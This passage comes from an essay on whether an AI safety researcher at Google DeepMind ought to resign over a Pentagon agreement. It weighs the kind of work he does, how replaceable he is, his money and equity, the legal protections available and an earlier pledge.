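The decision also depends on the kind of work a researcher does. Looking for signs of deception in Gemini is useful whoever the customer is, so the Pentagon agreement gives a researcher who does this less reason to resign. Someone who makes Gemini better at analysing images has more reason, because the improvement may help the military choose targets. Turner's work on making the model more dependable fell between these cases.

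People may also give up on voice too early because they take a narrow view of their role. Turner had pictured the "responsible" research scientist as someone who posts a tweet, sends a manager a worried message and never writes to executives uninvited. He says anger over Alex Pretti's death led him to do more than that. His bolder efforts didn't stop the agreement, but they got him a lunch with Dean and an answer from Hassabis, which a message to his manager probably wouldn't have done.

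If a researcher is easy to replace, the case for staying and the case for leaving are both weaker. If Google could hire someone just as good within a month, the researcher's departure would do little harm to safety and put little pressure on the company. The researcher can then reasonably decide on other grounds, such as whether they can bear to do the work. The choice is harder for people with rare skills, because their work contributes more to safety and their threats to resign put more pressure on the company. A safety team with only three people who understand a monitoring system might suffer badly if one of them resigned over a contract that the other two could do nothing about.

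Money affects whether a threat to resign is believable. An employee with a mortgage, a visa that depends on the job and unvested shares will find it hard to convince anyone that they are about to leave. Savings and somewhere else to work make the threat more credible. A reader of Turner's essay urged him to find a safety organisation that would fund his next project, because employees will be bolder if they know they will be supported after resigning. If that is right, funding people who resign would also give more influence to those who stay.

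Large shareholdings give researchers a financial reason to stay. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote in September that he would give up his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. Zeteo questioned whether he and his colleagues would say the same once the company's shares were worth billions. When Turner joined Google DeepMind, an acquaintance offered, as a safeguard, to consider him "a massive jerk" if he ever did anything selfish because of his Google shares.

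The law offers little protection for an objection like Turner's. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or serious dangers, while Turner objected that the agreement allowed things that were harmful but lawful. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects some safety employees who report catastrophic risks, but it excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Staff with security clearance are even more restricted, because disclosing classified information can be a crime. An employee with a similar objection has reason to check what the law covers before speaking, and may conclude that the safest form of protest is a resignation letter that reveals no secrets.

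When the other reasons for staying and leaving are about equal, an earlier promise can decide the question. A researcher who has never made one can reasonably stay at Google, do useful work on Gemini and argue against the next contract. Someone who signed the 2018 pledge has less freedom, and owes the public at least the explanation Turner asks for. Researchers can also decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell a few colleagues. They will then find it harder to keep changing those conditions once they have a good salary and friends at the office, and their managers will have more reason to believe them if they threaten to resign.
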